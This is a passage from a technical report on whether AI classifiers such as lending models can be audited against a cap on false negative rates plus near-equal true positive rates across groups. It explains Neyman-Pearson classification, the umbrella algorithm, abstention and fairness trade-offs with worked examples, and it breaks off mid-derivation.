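# Limiting false negatives and equalising true positive rates as an audit standard for AI decision systems

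## What is being asked, and the error rates involved

An audit standard for an AI decision system is a written requirement that an outside examiner can test the system against. The systems covered here are classifiers, programs that sort each case into one of two classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not, or scans that show a tumour and those that do not. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use them. A classifier works from incomplete information, so it rejects some people it should accept and accepts some it should reject.

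One candidate audit standard for AI decision systems has two requirements. The system may reject at most a stated share of the people who merit acceptance, and that share must be nearly the same in every group, for instance among women and among men. The first requirement comes from Neyman-Pearson classification, a method for building classifiers that keep one error rate under a fixed limit and make the other as small as possible. The method is based on Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's lemma on hypothesis tests. The second requirement is the equal opportunity criterion, which Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Whether the two make a good audit standard depends partly on values and partly on arithmetic. A lender with two groups of applicants illustrates the arithmetic.

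### A lender and two groups

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. A model gives each applicant a score, which is higher when repayment looks more likely, and the lender grants the loan if the score is above a threshold. Suppose also, for now, that we know whether each applicant would repay a loan, including those who are refused one.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
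|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, accepted | 720 | 400 | 1,120 |
| Would repay, rejected | 80 | 100 | 180 |
| Would default, accepted | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Would default, rejected | 160 | 450 | 610 |

Five rates follow from these counts.

| Rate | Calculation | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | would repay ÷ all applicants | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | accepted repayers ÷ all repayers | 90% | 80% | 86.2% |
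| False negative rate (FNR) | rejected repayers ÷ all repayers | 10% | 20% | 13.8% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | accepted defaulters ÷ all defaulters | 20% | 10% | 12.9% |
| Selection rate | accepted ÷ all applicants | 76% | 45% | 60.5% |

The TPR and the FNR always add up to 100%, since a creditworthy applicant either gets the loan or does not. The FNR is the share of creditworthy applicants who are rejected. It is easily confused with the share of rejected applicants who would have repaid, which is 80 of 240 (33%) in group A and 100 of 550 (18%) in group B. Group A fares worse by that measure, but group B fares worse by the FNR, because a creditworthy member of B is twice as likely to be rejected as one of A. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, draw the same distinction for disease screening. A test may mislabel a large proportion of the healthy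 people it classifies even when few of the people it labels positive are healthy.

### Type I, type II and one convention

Statisticians call the two mistakes type I and type II errors. The names cause confusion because type I usually means an error on whichever class the analyst has labelled 0. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, first equate the type I error with the false positive rate. In their cancer example, however, the type I error is telling a cancer patient that they are healthy, which a doctor would call a false negative. Tong and colleagues explain that the labels are arbitrary, so they use "type I" for the error that has priority. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity*, put defaulters in class 0, so their type I error is lending to a defaulter. They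 say in a footnote that they avoid the words "false positive" and "false negative" in developing their algorithm. Rava and Gang number the classes 1 and 2. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), who catalogued fairness definitions in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation".

The rest of this report uses the lender's labels. A positive (Y = 1) is a person who merits the favourable decision or, in detection tasks, a case the system should find. A type I error is a false positive, and a type II error is a false negative. Hardt and colleagues use the same labels in their study of credit scores.

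The labels "false positive" and "false negative" are swapped in one famous case. COMPAS is a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and ProPublica examined it in 2016. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) reanalyses the same data with reoffending coded as Y = 1, so a false positive there is a person the tool labelled high-risk who did not reoffend. If the favourable decision is release, that person merited release and did not get it, which is a false negative under the convention adopted here.

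### Equal opportunity and its neighbours

Write Ŷ = 1 for a decision to accept and G for an applicant's group. Equal opportunity, as Hardt and colleagues defined it, is the condition

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b).

The condition means that people who would repay have the same chance of getting the loan whichever group they belong to. It does not constrain how the lender treats people who would default. Equalised odds, the stricter criterion in the same work, also requires the FPR to match across groups. Demographic parity does not depend on the outcome Y and requires equal selection rates, P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b).

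The lender in the table fails all three criteria. If it lowers the threshold for group B until it accepts 450 of the 500 repayers, and also 150 of the 500 defaulters, the TPR is 90% in both groups and equal opportunity holds. The lender still fails equalised odds, because the FPR is 20% in A and 30% in B, and demographic parity, because the selection rates are 76% and 60%. A lender that predicted repayment perfectly would satisfy equal opportunity and equalised odds but fail demographic parity, since it would accept 80% of one group and 50% of the other. Hardt and colleagues count this against demographic parity. They add that a lender can meet it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the selection rates match.

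Equal opportunity is also easier to satisfy than equalised odds, the other criterion that uses outcomes. It needs only one threshold per group, provided the scores are spread continuously. Equalised odds generally requires some randomness, so that an applicant whose score falls between two cut-offs gets the loan with a fixed probability.

Fan and colleagues point out that exact equality is too much to ask of a classifier built from a finite sample. The usual relaxation comes from *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints* (Donini, Oneto and colleagues, 2018), which calls a model ε-fair if its errors on positives differ between two groups by at most ε. If the error is ordinary misclassification, ε limits the TPR gap, |TPR_a − TPR_b|, which equals the FNR gap, and setting ε = 0 gives equal opportunity. The TPR gap in the table is 10 percentage points.

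### The standard, and a close relative

The standard under examination is then

FNR ≤ β, and |TPR_a − TPR_b| ≤ ε for every pair of groups.

With β = 15% and ε = 5 points, the lender in the first table meets the first clause, with an overall FNR of 13.8%, but fails the second. The overall FNR is an average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share of the creditworthy applicants, so it can be low even when a small group's rate is high. The second clause limits how high that group's rate can be. If the overall rate is at most β and the gap is at most ε, no group's FNR can exceed β plus ε times the other groups' share of the creditworthy applicants. For group B that ceiling is about 18%.

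Neither clause limits the FPR, so a lender that accepts every applicant passes, with an FNR of zero and a gap of zero. This may not matter much in lending, because defaults cost the lender money. It matters more in detection, where a screening system that flags every scan would also pass.

The best-known published combination of the two ideas, by Fan and colleagues, limits the FPR instead of the FNR. It keeps the FPR below α and the TPR gap below ε, and minimises the FNR within those constraints without setting a ceiling on it. This suits a bank mainly worried about default, but it protects applicants much less. Suppose the lender accepts 400 of the 800 repayers in A, 250 of the 500 in B, and ten defaulters from each group. Its FPR is under 3% and its TPR gap is zero, but it has rejected half of the people who would have repaid. In the limiting case it rejects everybody, which also satisfies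 equal opportunity, as Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2019) note in *Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification*.

There are two versions, one that limits false negatives and one that limits false positives, and a result about one does not automatically apply to the other. Relabelling the classes does not help, because if creditworthy applicants become class 0, the method of Fan and colleagues limits the FNR but then controls the gap in false positive rates.

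Limiting both error rates is sometimes impossible if the system must decide every case. Rava and Gang observe that when creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants look much alike on paper, even someone who knew both distributions exactly might be unable to keep both rates under their limits. On the COMPAS data, a classifier that held one error rate to 25% had a rate well above 25% for the other. Rava and Gang propose leaving the uncertain cases undecided and referring them for further assessment.

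### What makes a specification checkable

A specification is checkable if an examiner can determine whether a system meets it. It has to name a population, because a classifier's false negative rate may differ between a bank's online applicants and its branch customers. It also needs a measurable quantity, a numerical limit, a confidence level, and a test that a system can fail.

Choosing the quantity is difficult because "creditworthy" has to be defined as something a person can look up in a file. In the credit-score data of Hardt and colleagues, a defaulter is anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account within the following 18 to 24 months. At a score of 620, the cut-off lenders commonly used for prime loans, the risk of default in this sense was 18%, while the risk of default on an individual new loan was about 2%. Many applicants are therefore negatives under one definition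 and positives under the other, so the FNR depends on which definition is used.

The confidence level is needed because an examiner sees only a sample. Hardt and colleagues call their criterion "easily checkable" because it depends only on how often each combination of decision, group and outcome occurs, which for two groups comes to eight numbers. They assume that those numbers are known and set sampling error aside, which a real examiner cannot do. If a system rejected 14 out of 100 creditworthy applicants in a sample, the true FNR could plausibly be anything from about 8% to about 22%, so the sample would not settle whether the system meets a 15% limit. A usable guarantee therefore takes the form that Fan and colleagues use, in which the probability that the error rate exceeds its limit is at most δ, and the probability that the gap exceeds its limit is at most γ.

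Such guarantees usually assume that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each case is drawn separately from one unchanging population. Five applications from the same household in a sample would violate independence, and a recession between the audit and the lending would change the population.

It also matters which side has to produce the evidence. Cherian and Candès distinguish flagging a group from certifying it. To flag a group, they test the hypothesis that the disparity is at most 0.05 and need enough evidence to reject it. A small sample then favours the system, since weak evidence produces no flag. To certify a group, they use confidence bounds and require the whole range of plausible disparities to lie within the limit, so a small sample produces no certificate. They regard a false certificate as the more serious mistake and give certificates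 the stricter guarantee. A standard meant to assure the public that a system keeps to its limits needs certificates, not just the absence of flags. Even a certificate has a narrow meaning, since Hardt and colleagues warn that satisfying their criterion does not conclusively prove fairness. They offer it as a way to find concerns that deserve a closer look.

### Building a classifier and checking someone else's

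Much of the mathematics behind the two clauses is meant for people who build classifiers. Tong and colleagues, for example, keep some labelled cases out of training as a calibration sample and use them only to set the threshold at a point where the guarantee holds. An auditor, however, receives a finished system from somebody else. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) distinguishes the model owner, who trains and deploys the system, from the auditor, who sends it queries. With white-box access the auditor has the model itself, and with black-box access only its answers. Cherian and Candès do not need the model, only an audit trail of predictions and true outcomes for cases that were not used in training.

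The builder and the examiner face different error probabilities. For the builder, δ is the chance that an unlucky calibration sample leads the procedure to a classifier that breaks the limit. The examiner tests one fixed classifier, and the risk is that an unlucky audit sample makes it appear to meet the limit when it does not. A lender that documents its use of a Neyman-Pearson procedure has therefore given a reason to expect compliance, but has not shown that the classifier now in use complies.

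The examiner also needs true outcomes. *P2NIA* (2025), a paper on auditing without exposing private data, calls access to them "a strong assumption". The lender in the table knows whether its 1,210 borrowers repaid. It doesn't know whether the other 790 applicants would have, and all 180 false negatives are among them.

Supporters of the standard want both a limit on false negative rates and equal true positive rates across groups. The alternatives are to limit each group's false negative rate without requiring equality, to apply one threshold to everyone and accept the resulting error rates, or to compare selection rates, which requires no outcome data. The choice among these four positions depends on three disputed points: whether an auditor can observe false negatives, how many labelled cases an audit needs, and how much of a guarantee still holds when the people a system is used on differ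 from those in the audit.

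## The case for a guaranteed error limit: the Neyman-Pearson method

A lender can put a price on each wrongful refusal and each default, then choose the threshold with the lowest total cost. People who favour a hard limit on the more serious mistake object that nobody can justify the prices. Scott and Nowak (2005), in *A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning*, ask how much worse it is to miss a malignant tumour than to flag a benign one, and doubt that anyone can answer objectively. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, calls the costs of such mistakes "difficult to quantify", since a wrong diagnosis brings anxiety and pain as well as bills. Huang adds that doctors already work with limits, because they fix the sensitivity, the medical name for the TPR, and then look for the test with the fewest false alarms.

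A limit is also easier to set in public than a cost for each kind of error. A regulator can decide that a lender may turn away at most 10% of creditworthy applicants, and people who disagree about the cost of a wrongful refusal may still accept that figure. Some limits follow from a practical constraint. In Scott and Nowak's example of a program that watches a computer network for intruders, the operator can set the FPR so that the number of alarms matches the staff available to check them. A limit on false negatives rarely follows from a constraint like this, so whoever writes 10% into a standard has to defend it as a judgement. A limit can also still imply a view about costs. Davenport et al. (2010) point out in *Tuning Support Vector Machines for Minimax and Neyman-Pearson Classification* that, under suitable conditions, each limit corresponds to some ratio of costs. But finding that ratio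 requires knowing the error rates accurately, and they are uncertain.

Another drawback of using costs is that minimising the total cost also requires the base rate. Scott and Nowak note that disease is far more common at a cancer research institute than in the general population, so the institute's records give the wrong base rate for that population. The FPR and the FNR each concern only one class and do not depend on how common that class is. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an example in which the scores of negatives and positives follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2 respectively, each with standard deviation 1. If the two classes are equally common, the threshold that minimises the total number of errors is 1, and the FPR is 16%. If positives become twice as common as negatives, that threshold falls to 0.65 and the FPR rises to 25.7%.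 A threshold of 1.65 keeps the FPR at 5% in both cases.

Rare conditions make the problem worse. Suppose 100 of 100,000 scans show a tumour. A system that misses half of the tumours and flags 1% of the healthy scans makes about 1,050 mistakes, while a system that labels every scan healthy makes only 100.

### The lemma of 1933

The limit rests on a lemma that Neyman and Pearson published in 1933. Let f₁(x) be how common a credit file x is among applicants who would repay, and f₀(x) how common it is among those who would default. The likelihood ratio is L(x) = f₁(x) / f₀(x). Among all rules that keep the FPR at or below α, the lemma identifies the one with the highest TPR. That rule accepts an applicant if L(x) is above some constant k, rejects if L(x) is below k, and accepts with a fixed probability if L(x) equals k. The lender chooses k and this probability so that the FPR is exactly α.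 The random step only matters when many applicants share the same ratio, but modern statements of the lemma, such as the one in *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems*, keep it.

Suppose there are only four kinds of credit file.

| Credit file | Share of repayers | Share of defaulters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long record, always on time | 40% | 5% | 8 |
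| Long record, some late payments | 30% | 15% | 2 |
| Short record | 20% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Recent missed payments | 10% | 50% | 0.2 |

With an FPR limit of 10%, the lender should first accept everyone who always paid on time. This uses 5 of the 10 percentage points and reaches 40% of the repayers. The other 5 points are enough to accept a third of the applicants with some late payments, which adds 10% of the repayers and brings the TPR to 50%. Using those 5 points on applicants with short records instead would have added only 3.3%. The likelihood ratio is the number of points of TPR that the lender gains for each point of FPR, so the best rule accepts the groups with the highest ratios first.

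The proof is short. Let φ*(x) be the probability that the lemma's rule accepts file x, and φ(x) the same probability for any other rule that respects the limit. Where f₁(x) is greater than k f₀(x), φ* is 1 and cannot be smaller than φ. Where f₁(x) is less than k f₀(x), φ* is 0 and cannot be larger than φ. For every x, then,

(φ*(x) − φ(x)) · (f₁(x) − k f₀(x)) ≥ 0.

Summing over all files gives

TPR(φ*) − TPR(φ) ≥ k · (FPR(φ*) − FPR(φ)) ≥ 0.

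The last step holds because φ* has a false positive rate of exactly α, and φ has a false positive rate of at most α. So no other rule within the limit can have a higher TPR than φ*.

The lemma also explains why ordinary prediction models are useful here. If π is the base rate, the probability that an applicant with file x will repay is π L(x) / (π L(x) + 1 − π), which rises whenever L(x) rises. A model that estimates this probability well ranks applicants in the same order as the likelihood ratio, whatever the base rate, and the lender only has to find the right threshold. (A generalised lemma covers several constraints at once, and Fan and colleagues use it to derive a separate threshold for each group.)

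### From known distributions to samples

Neyman and Pearson assumed that f₀ and f₁ are known. A lender has only past cases to estimate them from, so it can promise only an error limit that holds with high probability or on average.

According to Scott and Nowak, Cannon, Howse, Hush and Scovel gave the first theory of the problem in 2002. Their method starts from a fixed collection of classifiers, discards those whose sample FPR exceeds the limit α by more than a small tolerance, and picks the one with the lowest sample FNR from the rest. Cannon and colleagues proved that the true FPR is then very likely to be at most α + ε, where ε shrinks as the sample grows. Scott and Nowak found much tighter bounds, partly by letting the tolerance depend on the number of cases in each class, and their bounds do not require the base rate. The guarantee was still for α + ε, so a regulator who set a limit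 of 10% would be guaranteed only that the FPR was very likely to be no more than slightly above 10%.

Rigollet and Tong (2011), in *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints*, removed the excess by requiring the error in the sample to be below the limit by a margin. This made it very likely that the true error was below the limit itself, and they showed that the other error was close to the lowest possible. They derived the margin from conservative inequalities that hold for any distribution. Tong and colleagues later complained that methods of this kind could push the error much further below the limit than necessary or require more data than most users have.

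### Why the obvious threshold fails half the time

Choosing the threshold at which the error in the sample equals the limit does not reliably keep the true error below that limit. Tong and colleagues tested this approach on 1,000 simulated data sets of 1,000 cases each, using the same two bell curves as above and an FPR limit of 5%. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true FPR below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the error over five separate parts of the data, did no better.

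Suppose a lender has 100 past defaulters whose files were not used in training, and it wants an FPR of at most 10%. It sorts their scores and sets the threshold at the 90th smallest, so that 10 of the 100 are above it. This threshold is an estimate of the true cut-off, which exactly 10% of all defaulters exceed, and it is about as likely to be too low as too high. If it is too low, the true FPR is over the limit. In this example the probability of that is 58%, regardless of the model's quality.

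### The umbrella algorithm

Tong and colleagues solved the problem by calculating how far above the obvious threshold the lender must set its own. They called the method an umbrella algorithm because it works with any model that produces a score, including logistic regression, support vector machines and random forests. The steps for limiting the FPR are as follows.

1. Split the past defaulters at random into two halves. Train the model on one half together with all the repayers.
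2. Use the model to score the other half, the calibration sample. Call its size n and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each rank k from 1 to n, compute v(k), the probability that a threshold at the k-th smallest score would break the limit.
4. Take the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ.
5. Accept a new applicant if their score is higher than the k-th smallest calibration score.

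Statisticians call the k-th smallest value in a sample an order statistic, and the useful thing about order statistics is that v(k) has an exact formula. A threshold at the k-th smallest score breaks the limit when it lies below the true cut-off, and this happens exactly when at least k of the n calibration scores lie below the true cut-off. Each score does so independently with probability 1 − α. The number that do therefore follows a binomial distribution, the same one that governs repeated tosses of a biased coin, and

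v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. If many applicants share the same score, the true probability can be lower than v(k) but not higher.

The table shows v(k) for the lender with 100 calibration cases and a limit of 10%.

| Threshold | Calibration defaulters above it | Probability that the true FPR exceeds 10% |
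|---|---|---|
| 90th smallest score | 10 | 58.3% |
| 92nd | 8 | 32.1% |
| 94th | 6 | 11.7% |
| 95th | 5 | 5.8% |
| 96th | 4 | 2.4% |

With δ = 5%, the 95th score narrowly fails, so the lender has to use the 96th. Only 4% of the calibration cases may then be errors, although the limit is 10%. Over many repetitions the true FPR would average about 5%, half the limit, so the lender turns away some repayers it could have accepted. The gap narrows with more data. With 1,000 calibration cases, 84 (8.4%) may be errors.

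In the other direction there is a point at which the method stops working. The most cautious threshold available is the highest calibration score, and it breaks the limit with probability (1 − α)^n. If even that is more than δ, no rank will do. The lender therefore needs

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For δ = 5%, the formula gives a minimum of 29 calibration cases for a limit of 10%, 59 for a limit of 5% and 299 for a limit of 1%. (Tong and colleagues swap the figures in two of their examples. The formula gives 29 for α = 10% with δ = 5%, and 45 for α = 5% with δ = 10%.) At these minimums, the method allows no errors in the calibration sample, so the threshold may be so high that hardly anyone gets a loan.

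The guarantee holds for any model and any shape of score distribution. It covers a useless model as well as a good one, but the useless model will have a higher rate of the other type of error. The guarantee requires that, within each class, the calibration cases and future applicants are independent draws from the same distribution, and this is often untrue in deployment.

The result depends partly on how the data are randomly split, so Tong and colleagues suggest making several splits and combining the resulting classifiers by vote. The published version of their work, *Neyman-Pearson classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2018), tests this using logistic regression and a limit of 5%. With one split, 2.3% of the classifiers exceeded the limit, compared with 0.5% with fifteen splits. The average FNR stayed at 33% but varied less between data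 sets. The proof covers only a single split, so the evidence for voting comes from simulations alone.

Others have since extended the method. The software package *HNPclassifier* (2026) handles problems with more than two classes, ranked by importance, and sets thresholds one after another using order statistics in the same way. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the algorithm to multi-dimensional arrays of data.

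### Turning it into a limit on false negatives

The audit standard limits the FNR, so the calibration sample must consist of positives. The lender takes 100 past borrowers who repaid and whose files were not used in training, and sorts their scores. For a limit of 10% and δ = 5%, it accepts anyone who scores at least as high as the fifth smallest. Four of the 100 repayers score below that threshold. The calculation is the same as in the table, so the probability that the true FNR exceeds 10% is again 2.4%. The minimum sample sizes are also the same, except that they are now numbers of repayers.

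The literature treats swapping the two error rates as routine. Scott and Nowak mention it in a footnote. *Batch and online learning algorithms for nonconvex Neyman-Pearson classification* (Gasso, Pappaioannou and colleagues, 2011) constrains the FNR from the start. *Shift-adjusted Neyman–Pearson classifiers via single index modeling (SACSIM)* describes a clinical use for each version. A limit on the FPR suits a test that selects high-risk patients for treatment, and a minimum TPR suits a test that spares low-risk patients an unnecessary procedure.

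The lemma also applies to a limit on the FNR. With the four kinds of credit file and an FNR limit of 15%, the lender should start its refusals at the bottom of the table. It refuses everyone with recent missed payments, which excludes 10% of the repayers, and a quarter of those with short records, which excludes another 5%. It then accepts 42.5% of the defaulters, and no other rule within the limit accepts fewer. The files are ranked as before, and only the cut-off has moved. A lender whose information separates the two classes poorly may therefore have to accept many defaulters to meet the limit.

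Tong and colleagues tested the algorithm on a problem of this kind, using gene measurements from 498 samples of neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer. Of these samples, 176 came from high-risk patients. A false negative is a high-risk patient whom the classifier labels as not high-risk. They set both the limit and δ at 10%, and randomly split the data into training and test sets 1,000 times. The naive threshold in the table brings the error on the training data as close to 10% as possible without exceeding it.

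| Model and threshold | Average FNR | Test sets with FNR over 10% | Average FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, naive | 20.5% | 94% | 1.3% |
| Logistic regression, umbrella | 4.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| Random forest, naive | 53.2% | 100% | 0.3% |
| Random forest, umbrella | 5.1% | 11% | 12.9% |
| Naive Bayes, naive | 10.9% | 57% | 18.3% |
| Naive Bayes, umbrella | 1.9% | 4% | 76.3% |

The 11% for the random forest is consistent with the guarantee, because each test set held only about 44 high-risk patients and the measured FNR could exceed 10% by chance even if the true FNR did not. When the model is poor, keeping within the limit can produce many false positives, as the last row shows. Naive Bayes, a simple method that treats every gene as independent of the others, stayed within the limit but flagged three quarters of the patients who were not at high risk.

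Rare positives are a harder obstacle. Tong and colleagues also used data from the Early Warning Project, which tries to predict state-led mass killings. Among 6,365 observations, there were 60 in which a killing began the following year. If half of those go into the calibration sample, the algorithm has 30 cases to work with. At δ = 10%, it cannot guarantee a limit below about 7.4%, however good the model is. Tong and colleagues suggested a limit of 20%, which allows the system to miss one mass killing in five.

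*Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) offers a way to avoid the minimum sample size by assuming a parametric model, meaning a particular mathematical shape for the data. Huang's simulations show the risk if the assumed shape is wrong. They include a later method that assumes bell curves of the same shape in both classes and was meant to keep the TPR above 90% with a probability of 90%. When the two classes had different shapes, it kept the TPR above 90% in 52% of the data sets with 100 cases per class and in only 17% with 500 cases per class. The result was worse with more data because the estimated thresholds clustered more tightly around the wrong value.

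Wrong labels do less harm, at least when the mistake is that a few of the "repayers" in the calibration sample in fact defaulted. Their low scores pull the threshold down, so the lender accepts more people than the limit requires. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that noisy labels can make the umbrella algorithm too cautious. It corrects for this by choosing a less extreme rank, and proves that under some conditions the error still stays below the limit with high probability.

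### Fitted classifiers that miss their limit on average

The random forest in the table was meant to miss at most 10% of high-risk patients but missed 53%, far more than chance error in the threshold can explain. The threshold was based on the scores of the same patients used to train the model. A random forest fits its training cases almost perfectly, so those scores are little help in predicting how it will score other patients.

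Huang studied a milder form of this problem in classifiers that add up a few blood markers with different weights. A common way to build one is to choose the weights and threshold that give the lowest FPR in the sample while keeping the sample TPR at 95%. Huang simulated 1,000 data sets for each of several designs. With 100 patients and 100 healthy people, and six markers of which three were pure noise, the true TPR averaged 89.4%, so the average FNR was 10.6%, more than twice the intended 5%. With 500 people in each class and three useful markers, the true TPR averaged 94.0%, still short of the target.

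Huang attributes this to over-optimism. The search tries many combinations of weights and keeps the one that looks best in this sample, which is partly due to luck that will not recur. The threshold for a score fixed in advance is too low about as often as it is too high, but when the score is chosen on the same data, the threshold tends to err in one direction. Both this bias and the random error matter in small samples. Huang proved that the bias shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3), a little faster than the random error, which shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2).

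Huang estimates the bias and subtracts it. The method repeatedly splits the sample in half, fits a classifier to one half, and compares its threshold with the one the other half would have required. The difference, corrected for the smaller sample size, is how far to move the threshold. In the design with six markers and 100 people per class, this raised the average TPR from 89.4% to 94.0% and lowered the share of healthy people correctly cleared from 55.9% to 43.5%. Even with perfect knowledge of the distributions, a rule that kept to the limit could have cleared at most 46.6%, so the uncorrected classifier cleared more only because it broke the limit.

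An average TPR of 95% is weaker than what the audit standard requires. If a method gets the TPR right on average, roughly half of the classifiers it produces fall below the target, and a regulator has to assess one particular classifier. Huang's second version therefore aims for a 90% probability that the TPR is at least 90%. With 100 people per class and six markers, 69.0% of the uncorrected classifiers and 88.8% of the corrected ones reached the target. With 200 people per class, however, the corrected figure was 83.4%. The theory behind the correction covers the case where samples become very large, and it does not guarantee a result for any given sample size.

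The umbrella algorithm guarantees the error limit because it never uses the same cases to train the model and set the threshold. Huang calls this "statistically inefficient", since the calibration cases could have improved the model. The objection is strong for a hospital with few patients. In Huang's example, a breast cancer study with 64 patients and 52 healthy women, the corrected classifier had an estimated TPR of 95%, but the 95% lower confidence bound was only 88.4%. For an audit standard, holding out cases still seems worthwhile, because outsiders can then check the guarantee from a list of scores and labels without any theory about how the model was fitted.

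### Limiting both errors by leaving cases undecided

With naive Bayes, limiting the FNR did not keep the FPR low. Rava and Gang's abstaining classifier limits both rates by using two thresholds. It accepts applicants who score above the upper threshold, rejects those who score below the lower one, and refers everyone in between.

Finding two thresholds is harder than finding one. For each possible pair, Rava and Gang count the decisions and mistakes among the calibration cases of each class, and use the counts to measure how strong the evidence is that the error rate is below its limit. A pair passes if the evidence is strong enough for both classes. There may be thousands of pairs, so some with an error rate above its limit could pass by chance. The usual safeguard is to require stronger evidence when there are more pairs. Rava and Gang avoid this by proving that, within a class, a single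 random sequence bounds the evidence for all the pairs that exceed the limit, and they calculate the exact probability that this sequence reaches the level required to pass. They then combine all the passing pairs into one rule that decides as many cases as possible. With probability at least 1 − δ, both of the rule's true error rates are within their limits.

Each class needs its own calibration sample, and the two classes share the allowance δ. At δ = 5%, this raises the minimum from 29 to 35 cases per class for limits of 10%, and from 59 to 72 for limits of 5%.

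The drawback of abstaining is that some people get no decision. Rava and Gang tested the method on COMPAS data for 6,172 defendants and on the records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, some of whom defaulted. The table gives the average share of test cases left undecided.

| Limit on both error rates | COMPAS | Credit card default |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | – | 99.94% |
| 15% | – | 87.6% |
| 20% | 95.8% | 58.7% |
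| 25% | 64.0% | 36.8% |
| 30% | 35.5% | 13.5% |

A bank that wanted both error rates below 10% would have to refer nearly every client to a human. Most of this seems to come from the overlap between the two classes rather than from the method, though calibration adds to it. In a simulation with two overlapping bell curves, error limits of 10% and 500 calibration cases per class, the best possible rule left 19.4% of cases undecided and Rava and Gang's rule left 42.2%. When the curves were further apart, the figures were 0% and 1.7%.

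The error rates also cover only the cases that the classifier decides. Suppose 1,000 applicants would repay, and the system accepts 180 of them, rejects 20 and refers 800 to loan officers. Its FNR among decided cases is 10%. If the loan officers reject 30% of the creditworthy applicants they see, they turn down another 240, and the FNR of the whole process is 26%. A system that decides nothing has an error rate of zero by Rava and Gang's definition. Their classifier decided nothing in 570 of 1,000 trials on the COMPAS data with limits of 20%.

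An audit standard that permitted abstention would therefore have to cap the share of undecided cases or measure the FNR on final decisions, whoever makes them. It would also have to account for who is left undecided. Rava and Gang's method decides as many cases as it can without regard to group, so if the model separates repayers from defaulters less well in group B than in group A, more of group B will have to wait for a human decision. The umbrella algorithm also ignores group differences, since its limit applies only to the overall FNR.

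## The case for adding equal true positive rates

Limiting the overall error rate can widen the gap between groups. Fan and colleagues found this in credit card records from Taiwan. An ordinary random forest rejected 5.8% of the clients who did not default, and the rates for men and women differed by 1.7 percentage points on average. When the umbrella algorithm held the FPR to 10%, the average gap grew to 5.0 points and exceeded a 5-point limit in 46% of runs. In a simulation with three groups, the same step raised the largest gap from 13 points to 49. A strict threshold falls in the middle of the repayers' scores, where a small difference between groups affects many more people than it does among the lowest scorers.

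A limit on false negatives limits the gap in true positive rates more tightly, except when one group is small. If two groups have equally many creditworthy applicants and the overall false negative rate (FNR) is 5%, neither group's FNR can exceed 10%. But if one group has only 5% of the creditworthy applicants, a lender could reject all of them and still have an overall FNR of 5%.

### Limits from the regulator, optimisation by the firm

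One way to balance profit and fairness would be to write down a social welfare function, a formula that gives weight to both, and have the algorithm maximise it. Fan and colleagues doubt that this is practicable, since social preferences are hard to measure and a poor proxy can lead the algorithm astray. They prefer a regulatory approach, in which a firm pursues its own aims once it has met fixed limits. Their programme is

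minimise FNR, subject to FPR ≤ α and |TPR_a − TPR_b| ≤ ε.

In Fan and colleagues' loan example, the bank chooses α according to the risk it can bear, while regulation or social norms determine ε. Any conflict between the two limits raises the FNR, so the bank rejects more creditworthy applicants. The researchers assume that these rejections do less economic harm than extra defaults, and that an established bank with many customers can afford them. The applicants might disagree, and a standard written on their behalf would limit the FNR itself.

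The cost of the gap limit depends on what causes the gap. If a lender treats women worse out of prejudice, ending the practice costs it little, because the prejudice has nothing to do with repayment. If group membership correlates with something that affects repayment but that the lender cannot observe, equal TPRs may mean lending to riskier people. Fan and colleagues admit that the two causes are hard to separate in practice.

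Their advice on choosing the numbers is weaker. For α, they point to the share of US credit card holders who fall behind on their payments, which has varied between 1.5% and 6.8% in recent decades. That is the share of accepted customers who default, whereas the FPR is the share of defaulters who get accepted, and the two can differ widely. In the Taiwanese data, the ordinary random forest accepted 63% of the defaulters, yet only 16% of the clients it accepted were defaulters. For ε, they mention a customary tolerance of about 20%, alongside the 80% rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, but that rule applies to the ratio of selection rates.

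### One likelihood ratio threshold per group

The 1933 lemma covers a single limit. The generalised Neyman-Pearson lemma, which Fan and colleagues take from a textbook by Lehmann and Romano, covers several, provided that each limited quantity is a sum to which every accepted applicant adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The TPR, the FPR and the difference between two groups' TPRs are all such sums. The lemma gives each limit a weight of zero or more. A rule is optimal if it meets every limit exactly and accepts exactly those applicants who add more to the TPR than to the weighted sum of the limited quantities.

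Suppose that group b has the higher FNR when there is no gap limit. Let r_a and r_b be the two groups' shares of all repayers, and d_a and d_b their shares of all defaulters. Let L_a(x) and L_b(x) be the likelihood ratios within each group. If k₁ is the price of a point of FPR and k₂ the price of a point of gap, the best rule is

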